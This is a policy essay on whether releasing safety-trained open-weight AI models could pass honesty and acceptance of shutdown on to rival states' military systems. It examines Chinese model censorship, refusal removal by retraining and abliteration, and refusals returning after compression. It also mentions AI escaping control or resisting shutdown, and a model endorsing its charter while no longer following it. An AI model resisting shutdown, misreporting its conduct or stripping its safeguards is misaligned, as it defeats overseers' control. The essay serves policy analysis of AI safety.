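Operators also benefit from honest models, but governments want other things from their models too. *Hawkish AI?*, from the American think tank CSIS, advises national security organizations to use fine-tuning, among other methods, to make a model's outputs match "strategic objectives and political intent". A rival's agencies would presumably want the same, and political intent can conflict with honesty. Semafor reports that one DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence that China's detention camps for Uyghurs existed. Training a model to say this teaches it to deny well-documented facts, at least on some subjects.

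Nobody seems to have measured whether that habit spreads to the reports a model gives its own operators. Naseh and colleagues did find that as they added more censored answers about Taiwan, their model more often skipped its written reasoning on unrelated science questions. Skipping the reasoning leaves operators with less to check, though it isn't lying.

### What happened when Western users adopted Chinese weights

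Western companies that build on Chinese models are in much the same position as a rival state that builds on American ones, because they inherit behavior that a foreign state wanted and that they mostly did not want. The behavior they have kept is therefore a rough test of this reasoning.

Official and academic evaluations agree that the political behavior of Chinese models is built into their weights. Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same requests, set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Models developed in China were much more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. They refused especially often when asked to help people organize, even for peaceful activity in support of the government. The study doesn't establish whether regulation, training data or something else caused this pattern. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues,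 2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures and found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's home audience.

CAISI estimated that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. According to a commentary in Just Security, CAISI has found that alignment with the party's talking points increases with every new Chinese model. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that claim, because it was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's earlier R1-0528 and less censored in English.

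Some of this behavior survives in derivatives. *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues for the China Media Project, tested models from ten companies, including some that had built on Chinese weights, and found none completely free of official Chinese messaging. Abeja, a Japanese company with government funding, built a model on Qwen2.5. When asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model answered in Chinese and once said it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. NurAI, a Malaysian model for Muslim users, appeared to revert to DeepSeek's behavior when questioned in Chinese. The study asked each question only a few times, so it shows that the behavior can persist but not how often.

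Some companies made no attempt to remove R1's censorship. The China Media Project (2025) tried Nvidia's hosted version of R1 and found no sign of retraining. Nvidia's product information made customers partly responsible for adapting the model. Many customers might never notice the censorship, because it depends on the task. Naseh and colleagues found no censorship when R1 summarized or translated politically sensitive articles, even though it gave stock answers to direct questions on the same subjects.

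These cases suggest that inherited behavior can last without anyone valuing it, provided it rarely gets in the way. Honesty or respect for oversight could last this way in a released American model, but a military unit would run into the model's refusals almost immediately.

Political behavior seems to transfer less reliably when a developer copies only a model's outputs. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, from the San Francisco laboratory CTGT, describes an attempt to improve the financial reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss by training it on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT then compared answers to 152 pairs of questions, one about China and the other about a similar subject elsewhere. The trained model kept the political behavior of the American weights it started with. This supports the proposal's emphasis on weights, though CTGT tested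 only one pairing of models.

Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama censored just 0.15% of their 10,030 prompts. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that it refused requests in every category of politically sensitive Chinese topics they listed, while the original Llama refused in none. The methods probably explain much of the difference. Rager and colleagues used an automated search that made the model list sensitive terms, tested each one, and then used the refused terms to find more. Such a search can uncover refusals that are rare in ordinary questions. DeepSeek therefore seems to have added some Chinese political refusals to an American model, perhaps by accident, while keeping much of its existing safety.

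### R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI company, went further and deliberately replaced R1's political behavior. It identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further on these prompts. It released the resulting model, R1 1776, in February 2025. The model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, judged by human reviewers and language models, and reports that the new model reasoned as well as the original.

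Independent tests partly support the company's claim. Naseh and colleagues tested R1 1776 on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found no refusals or stock answers. This is strong evidence that further training can remove a behavior that a model's new owner dislikes, at least on direct questions in English.

The replacement was less thorough elsewhere. In March 2025 the China Media Project found that the free hosted version of R1 1776 gave more nuanced answers in English but largely unchanged ones in Chinese. It still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. One likely reason is that Perplexity was running a compressed copy. Rager and colleagues tested a 70-billion-weight R1 1776 and found that it refused none of ten sensitive topics when each weight was stored in 16 bits, but all ten when each was stored in 8. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had used the compressed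 version, and the company fixed the problem by April 8.

A rival might suppress an inherited safeguard without fully erasing it. The safeguard could then return when a military unit compressed the model for weaker hardware. Anyone who retrains a model and tests only the full-precision version could miss this problem. But a rival that found refusals returning could simply train them out again, as Perplexity's quick fix suggests.

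R1 1776 may also have become less accurate about the subjects Perplexity retrained it on. Naseh and colleagues got around the original R1's censorship and compared its answers to 600 of the prompts with R1 1776's. One judging model rated the original more factual 58% of the time and another 62.5%, though the margin is uncertain because the judges were language models. In one answer, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which shows that retraining it to answer such questions did not always make its answers accurate.

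### Whether removal is selective

A rival state that removes a model's refusals might also damage safeguards it wants to keep, such as honesty or acceptance of shutdown. Few measurements of this effect exist, and their results are mixed.

Most of the relevant studies concern abliteration, which removes the direction in a model's internal activations that leads it to refuse requests. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) applied the method to a model that was too reluctant to discuss crimes. Scores for knowledge, common sense and following instructions moved by at most one point, but the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell by 7.1 points. The altered model's summaries were sometimes more faithful, because they kept crucial details of an offence that the original model left out. *Abliteration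 Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) also reports unintended effects on how several families of models make decisions.

Removing refusals doesn't necessarily change what a model asserts. Colville and colleagues say that versions of DeepSeek abliterated to remove refusals would discuss forbidden subjects but still presented them in line with official Chinese policy. If other dispositions are similarly separate from refusals, a military laboratory could remove the refusals and keep many of those dispositions. But a political slant differs from a willingness to be switched off, so this is only weak evidence that such a willingness would survive.

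R1 1776 was an attempt in the opposite direction, since Perplexity aimed to remove political refusals and leave safety alone. In the comparison by Rager and colleagues, the compressed version of the model still refused requests about weapons and explosives, but its political refusals had also returned. The result therefore can't establish that Perplexity removed one kind of refusal without weakening the other.

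None of these studies measured whether a model became less honest with its operators or less willing to accept shutdown after losing its refusals. For the race argument, this is the most important thing to measure. Emergent misalignment is a reason to worry, but abliteration doesn't train the model on bad behavior, so its side effects could be quite different.

### China's interest in controllable AI

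China's leaders say they want AI that stays under control. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called on countries to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability" and ended by urging better measures to guard against loss of control. A government with these aims has a reason to keep a model's honesty and acceptance of shutdown, whoever trained the model.

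The words are broader than they may sound in English, however. Webster points out that "security" and "safety" are generally the same word in Mandarin, and cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for the view that "control" covers more than an AI system going rogue. Political control is probably part of what Xi meant. But the broader meaning doesn't remove the motive, because a state determined to control what its citizens say has no obvious reason to tolerate a military system that ignores orders.

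It is less clear how much Chinese institutions would spend to act on that motive. In 2025 China's internet regulator published a safety framework that prominently mentioned "catastrophic risks" from AI without defining them. Colville and colleagues suspect that the phrase was mainly for foreign readers, and cite researchers who concluded that frontier AI safety comes second to development and economic growth in China. Chinese experts have also told Webster that the United States would probably lose control of an AI system first because it is ahead. If officials share that view, they may expect to have time to respond and see less need for expensive precautions now.

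A race would make the problem worse, because a rival can't repair a weakened safeguard until it notices the change. Operators notice a refusal the first time it stops their work, but they might not discover that a system resists shutdown until they try to switch it off. Asking the system might not help, since the model in Baines and colleagues' shipping experiment kept endorsing its charter after it had largely stopped following it. A PLA team with a short deadline would probably test whether the model did its job and leave subtler tests for later.

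A rival could therefore value control over the model and still lose the dispositions that support it. The releasing state could reduce that risk by publishing, alongside the model, tests of whether it is honest and accepts being shut down. The rival could inspect the tests and run them after each round of training without revealing that it was using the model.

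## What a release gives away, set against the safety it may pass on

A rival program is most likely to build on foreign weights when they are better than anything it can get at home, which is also when they would add most to its capabilities. Chinese military researchers started using Llama when it was among the best open models and mostly stopped once Chinese models had caught up. A state that wants to pass on safety therefore has to give away capability too, and it needs some way to weigh the safety benefit against the capability it gives away.

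### A rough model of the trade

Six quantities are enough for a rough calculation:

$$\text{net reduction in risk} = q\,(p\,e\,r - g) - m$$

- $q$ is the chance that the rival adopts the weights.
- $p$ is the chance that the rival's AI escapes control and causes a catastrophe if the state releases nothing.
- $e$ is the fraction by which the model's safety would cut that risk if all of it survived.
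- $r$ is retention, the share of the safety that does survive.
- $g$ is the extra risk from the capability the rival gains.
- $m$ is the extra risk from everyone else who downloads the model and misuses it.

The bracket covers what happens if the rival adopts the model. The rival inherits some safety, which lowers the risk by $p\,e\,r$, and gains some capability, which raises it by $g$. Misuse by others is outside the bracket because criminals can download the model whether or not the rival adopts it. Adding these terms treats a lost war, an escaped system and an engineered epidemic as equally bad, but a government might well weigh them differently.

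The numbers that follow are purely illustrative. Let $p$ be 10%, $e$ be 0.5 and $g$ be 0.5 percentage points. If all the safety survived, it would cut the risk by 5 points, so at retention $r$ it cuts the risk by $5r$ points. Leaving $m$ aside, the release breaks even when

$$r = \frac{g}{p\,e} = \frac{0.5}{10 \times 0.5} = 10\%.$$

The chance of adoption changes the size of the gain or loss but not this threshold. With a 30% chance of adoption and 50% retention, the gain is $0.3 \times (2.5 - 0.5) = 0.6$ points. The release is then worthwhile if misuse by others adds less than that.

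Here $r$ has to mean the retention of dispositions such as honesty and acceptance of shutdown, because refusals do little to stop a system from escaping its operators. Ordinary fine-tuning usually left most of a model's measured refusals in place, which would meet the 10% threshold, but nobody has measured how much of these other dispositions a rival's derivative keeps. In OpenAI's experiment with good-conduct documents, most of the benefit disappeared on realistic tests after further training, so the true figure could be below 10%.

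The threshold also changes greatly with the other numbers. If $p$ were 1%, a release would need 100% retention to break even. If $p$ stayed at 10% but the inherited dispositions would prevent only a tenth of escapes, it would need 50%. It is easy to set $e$ too high, because it should measure the improvement over whatever the rival would have used instead. Chinese developers already do some safety training of their own, so comparing with a model that has none would overstate the benefit.

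The formula also assumes that a rival would use its AI in the same way however safe it was. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this. It compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which could help Chinese organizations "drive faster and more dangerously". If the rival expands its risky uses by a fraction $d$, the remaining risk is $p(1-er)(1+d)$, and the safety gain disappears when

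$$d = \frac{e\,r}{1 - e\,r}.$$

If $e$ is still 0.5 and half of the safety survives, the rival would have to expand its risky uses by a third to cancel the benefit. If only a tenth survives, an expansion of about 5% would be enough. The release is therefore dangerous when the rival trusts the model because of its reputation for safety, but the rival's own training has removed most of that safety.

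### What the rival would gain

In a 2024 report on open weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US Commerce Department agency, examined what rivals gain from them. Its section *Geopolitical Considerations* explains that a country building on a free American model saves the cost of training its own and can spend the money on other things, such as specialized military versions. The country's engineers can also study how the model works. Leading Chinese laboratories had already used Llama's architecture and training process to build models that performed about as well as Llama. A military can run the weights on its own machines, where the American developer can't see how they are used.

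NTIA was also concerned that open weights undercut export controls on chips. The controls are meant to limit how much computing a rival can put into training, but a rival can use a published model without training it. Running the model still takes chips, though far fewer than training it would. NTIA called the additional risk to military and intelligence research "unknown" and expected it to vary by country.

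When NTIA wrote this, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models developed abroad, but that is no longer true. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the leading models on December 3, using an index that combines many tests of ability. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level an American closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models, even though Amazon had published it only two days before.

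Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found in May that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since the start of the year. The gap on its index was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry estimated it for Epoch at six to seven months, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3 (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

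The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber skills directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, put the gap between open-weight and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. The higher one comes from a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in the attack as a closed model nearly seven months older. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, with Kimi doing as well on three new simulated networks as a closed model from June.

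The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote in November that the United States can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. Their claim is a little stronger than their evidence. Their main example, GLM-5.3, could build programs to exploit software flaws about as well as a closed American model from five months earlier, but Barry estimates a gap of at least six months for the same model. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) objects to any single figure because it doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched. A state planning a release would have to ask which abilities a rival program lacks, and the answer might differ for coding, weapons research and planning.

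On Raschka's figures, an American release would have to come from the latest three months of American progress to beat China's best open-weight model. By the same measure, a company that published the best model it sells would give away at most about three months of progress. Raschka notes that laboratories may have stronger private models, and publishing one of those would give away more.

Three months may be a lot to give away. RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading laboratories becomes much faster. The essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* quotes Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, on the possibility that small leads grow by themselves in a race to build AI. If AI begins to do most AI research, three months could then be worth more than a year is now. The same release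 would then have a much larger $g$, so a state planning to use this strategy would do better to use it early.

A rival that can already copy much of what a closed model does gains less from receiving its weights, which is another reason $g$ may be smaller. The House committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities that its developers extracted from American models through distillation. Still, a download would give the rival the whole model at once, without the time, access and effort that distillation takes.

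### Releases ahead of the rival's best model and behind it

The table applies the model to three possible releases, keeping $p$ at 10% and $e$ at 0.5. Each month of lead over the rival's best model is assumed to add half a point to $g$ and a tenth of a point to $m$. The chances of adoption are guesses too. The last three columns show the net reduction in risk, in percentage points, at different levels of retention.

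| Release, compared with the rival's best model | Chance of adoption | $g$ | $m$ | 10% retention | 50% retention | 90% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months behind | 4% | 0 | 0 | +0.02 | +0.10 | +0.18 |
| One month ahead | 30% | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.10 | +0.50 | +1.10 |
| Three months ahead | 70% | 1.5 | 0.3 | −1.00 | +0.40 | +1.80 |

The release three months behind, like Amazon's Ergo, can't do much harm because everyone can already download something better. It can't do much good either, because the rival is unlikely to use it. The release three months ahead is the best of the three if 90% of the safety survives and by far the worst if only 10% does. With these numbers, it is better than the one-month lead only if more than 55% survives.

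Releasing a model slightly better than the rival's best looks like a good compromise, and it might do better than the table suggests. Lambert and Brand found that developers respond to small leads in quality. If the rival's programs do too, adoption would jump as soon as a release passed the rival's best model, while the release would still give away little capability.

That pattern comes from developers worldwide, though, and a military program may need a stronger reason to switch. The PLA has set aside its preference for domestic technology to request Nvidia's chips, but those were clearly better than Chinese ones. A one-month lead might be enough to persuade a civilian company in Shanghai to switch, but not a military laboratory in the same city. The formula should use the chance of adoption by the program whose AI is most likely to escape control, which may be the program least willing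 to use American weights.

Small leads also don't last, so the releasing state would have to keep publishing, and each release would have to beat rival models whose developers had learned from the previous release. Over several rounds, the state could use up much of the lead from its closed models. The formula omits this loss because it covers only a single release.

### Misuse by everyone else

An example of the harm that $m$ stands for occurred in South Korea over a few days in late September and early October 2026, when somebody broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The company behind a closed model might have noticed such an attack and closed the attacker's account. AISI points out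 that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses this option, along with the ability to monitor use, improve safeguards as people find ways around them, or withdraw the model.

Cost does little to prevent misuse. One full attempt at AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

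Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24 whose signatories include Amazon, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, takes a more hopeful view. It acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find and fix more problems than one company can. They add that closed models can also fail or leak, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

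Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that the reverse could easily be true. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while producing and delivering a vaccine takes years even in the best case. Amodei wanted testing before release to settle such questions. Both sides may be right, but about different subjects. A defender can use an open model to find a software flaw and fix it the same afternoon, but there is no equivalent fix for a new virus. For the same reason, a state could lower $m$ by leaving virology out of the model, and it should lose few users by doing so.

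In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI risk, argues that the first serious crimes committed with open-weight models would probably lead governments to restrict them before anything much worse happened, because governments rarely act on warnings but tend to overreact to disasters. He admits that this might not work for bioterrorism, since attempts are so rare that none might occur while AI goes from slightly helpful to extremely helpful. A second weakness is that a ban can stop new releases but can't delete the copies people already have, so every copy of the model used in the first disaster would still work.

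The misuse that matters for this proposal is the amount one more release would add. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already free to download, so a weaker American model with similar knowledge would give criminals almost nothing new. Only a model more capable than the existing open-weight ones would add much to $m$, and that is also the kind a rival would want.

### Positions in Washington and the AI industry

Most of the public debate has focused on whether American companies should use Chinese weights and whether governments should restrict open weights. Few participants have asked whether a rival's military would inherit anything useful. NTIA came close to this question in 2024, when it suggested that other nations building on American open models might make it more likely that leading AI technologies, including their safety and security protections, would uphold democratic values, though it added that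 this was "not a given". It listed this possible benefit alongside the military risks but did not estimate either.

In the statement, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. Amodei's main fear, which is close to the reverse of the race argument, is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. That danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. The most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services.

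Anyone who shares this concern should be wary of the whole proposal. A Chinese military AI that reliably obeyed its commanders would be safer by the standard of $p$, but it would also be what Amodei fears. Honesty towards operators and acceptance of shutdown make such a system more useful to the people in charge. The formula can count this usefulness as part of $g$, but then $g$ grows as more safety survives, and high retention is no longer clearly good. Whether to release then depends largely on whether a rival losing control of its AI seems worse than a rival keeping control of it.

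The same concern leads Amodei to prefer three measures: ending sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with China's participation if possible. He says distillation can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's. Publishing a leading model would close that gap entirely, so it is hard to reconcile with the first two measures. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain from some restrictions on open ones. Amodei denies that he is trying to protect its business, and he does argue in the statement against the ban that would have protected it most directly.

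The open letter's signatories, by contrast, call distillation a legitimate and widely used technique, and want targeted legal action against unlawful copying instead of broad limits. They ask the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, along with shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. Their reasons are competition, lower costs and customers' control over their own data.

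Hedlin gives the most weight to safety. Hedlin suggests that the government commit to paying developers once they deliver models that meet performance and safety criteria, and that federal agencies prefer secure American open-weight models wherever they need to customize a model or run it themselves. Hedlin also proposes that companies with the best closed models sell "distillation rights" to American open-weight developers, who could then legally train on those models' outputs. This could help American releases overtake Chinese ones, which would make adoption more likely, but it would also pass some of the closed models' capabilities to anyone who downloaded the result, including the PLA. Hedlin's case for American leadership is persuasive for countries choosing between an American model and a Chinese one, but it doesn't show that Chinese programs would adopt the American one.

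The House committees make a similar recommendation out of a different concern. Under the heading "Build the American Alternative", they call for the United States to offer open-weight models that can compete with China's. They compare Chinese AI to Huawei's network equipment, which spread because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove that equipment. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described a bill with the related aim of promoting American open models and publicizing the risks of Chinese ones.

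The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described their country's approach as combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In other words, some Chinese researchers see free weights as a way to make other countries dependent. Officials who share that view would surely interpret an American release the way the House committees have interpreted China's. This is a reason to think official adoption is unlikely, even for an excellent model.

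### Nuclear safety technology as a precedent

During the Cold War, American officials shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. An accidental or unauthorized Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. The argument for making a rival's AI safer is similar, since its failures could also harm other countries.

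Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, studied why the United States shared nuclear safety and security technology with some countries and not others. American officials shared basic methods with the Soviet Union and later more complex ones with Russia, but withheld complex methods from China and Pakistan. Ding argues that the technology's complexity helps explain the difference. The idea of a coded lock is easy to pass on, but for a more elaborate safeguard, experts have to teach each other practical know-how that isn't in any manual. They must do this without revealing secrets about their weapons, which is possible only if earlier cooperation has built some trust. RAND draws the same lesson for AI and recommends that American and Chinese experts begin talking well before they need to cooperate.

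The comparison supports the proposal in one respect. Weights already contain the results of their developer's know-how, so a rival can run a well-behaved model without meeting the developer or learning how it made the model behave well. This is valuable now because the United States and China have little trust to draw on. Their official engagement on nuclear security has broken down, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats and co-hosted unofficial talks between experts near Beijing in July 2026. But once the rival trains the model further, its engineers need that know-how to notice and repair what they have damaged.

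The comparison fails in other respects. A coded lock is separate from the bomb, and the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so sharing the lock did not add to its arsenal. A released model contains both the capabilities and the safeguards, so the United States would in effect be supplying a warhead with a lock fitted. The new owner could remove some of the model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. Officials sharing nuclear safeguards also knew that their locks worked, but nobody can yet offer that assurance about a disposition such as accepting shutdown, even in the original model.

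Soviet leaders had strong reason to install a device that gave them more control over their own officers. A rival state has a similar reason to keep a model's training to accept correction, but not its training to refuse military work. The nuclear precedent therefore gives more reason to hope that a rival would keep the first kind of training than the second.

RAND reports that American officials feared better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at a higher state of readiness, leaving the world less safe overall. More dependable AI could similarly encourage a rival to hand over military decisions that it would otherwise have left to people. Releasing a safety-trained model would then improve safety only if the model's greater dependability outweighed the added risk from this bolder use.

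### Sharing methods, data or papers without weights

The United States gave the Soviet Union something closer to a method than to a finished weapon, and states could treat AI safety in the same way. They could publish training procedures, safety datasets and tests while keeping their weights private. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that states would give up "one second of lead time" by doing this and set back the doomsday clock by ten minutes. It also argues that state agencies won't do this voluntarily, so legislatures would have to require it, with an independent authority to decide what counts as an alignment method.

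The essay lists interpretability tools (methods for working out what happens inside a model) and evaluation benchmarks among the methods that add little capability. RAND uses almost the same examples to argue that safety and capability don't separate cleanly. Interpretability research has occasionally inspired more efficient model designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers short of chips. A test of a model's ability to attack computer networks could become training material for that ability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach a model the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as any other values. These examples show that $g$ is above zero for methods, but not that it is nearly as large as it is for publishing a leading model.

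Publishing safety-training methods instead of weights also lets the rival apply the safety training last. Safety in released weights has to survive everything the rival does to the model afterwards. With a published method, the rival can first train its model for its own purposes, then add the safety training and repeat it whenever tests show a decline, so retention could be close to 100%. Publishing a method also avoids giving criminals a finished model to download.

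The disadvantage is that the rival has to choose to do the work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does, that 90% of the benefit survives, and that publication adds 0.05 points of risk from capability whether or not the rival uses the method for safety. With $p$ and $e$ as before, the result is

$$0.1 \times (10 \times 0.5 \times 0.9) - 0.05 = 0.40 \text{ points}.$$

That is close to the 0.50 points from the release with a one-month lead and 50% retention, and the most the state can lose is 0.05 points. If the rival had a 1% chance of doing the work, the result would be slightly below zero. A race makes that lower chance more plausible, but China Unicom's repair of DeepSeek's models shows that some Chinese developers do this work without pressure from abroad.

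Releasing a dataset gives away more than publishing a paper but less than releasing model weights. OpenAI's researchers reused Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI in a different model. A rival could easily do the same, and the documents contain little that a weapons laboratory would want. An entire filtered pretraining collection would give away much more, since good training text is one of the main things needed to build a capable model.

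RAND prefers cooperation that avoids technical subjects. It recommends exchanging experience of risk management, agreeing on "red lines" for dangerous behavior, and comparing systems for reporting incidents. Other countries may be able to learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of its AI regulations required some form of it when RAND wrote in January 2025. This kind of cooperation gives away the least and needs no released model, but it also has the least direct effect on how a rival's system behaves.

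A state could combine these options by publishing a safety method together with a model several months behind the rival's best, as a working example. The rival would have no reason to deploy that model, which would add little to anyone's capabilities. But the rival's engineers could examine the model, run the accompanying tests, see what the safety training changed, and check that their own version of the training had the same effect. This would give them some of the practical know-how that Ding considers hard to transfer. The Allen Institute already publishes its Olmo 3 models in roughly this way, with the data, code and intermediate versions from every stage of training.
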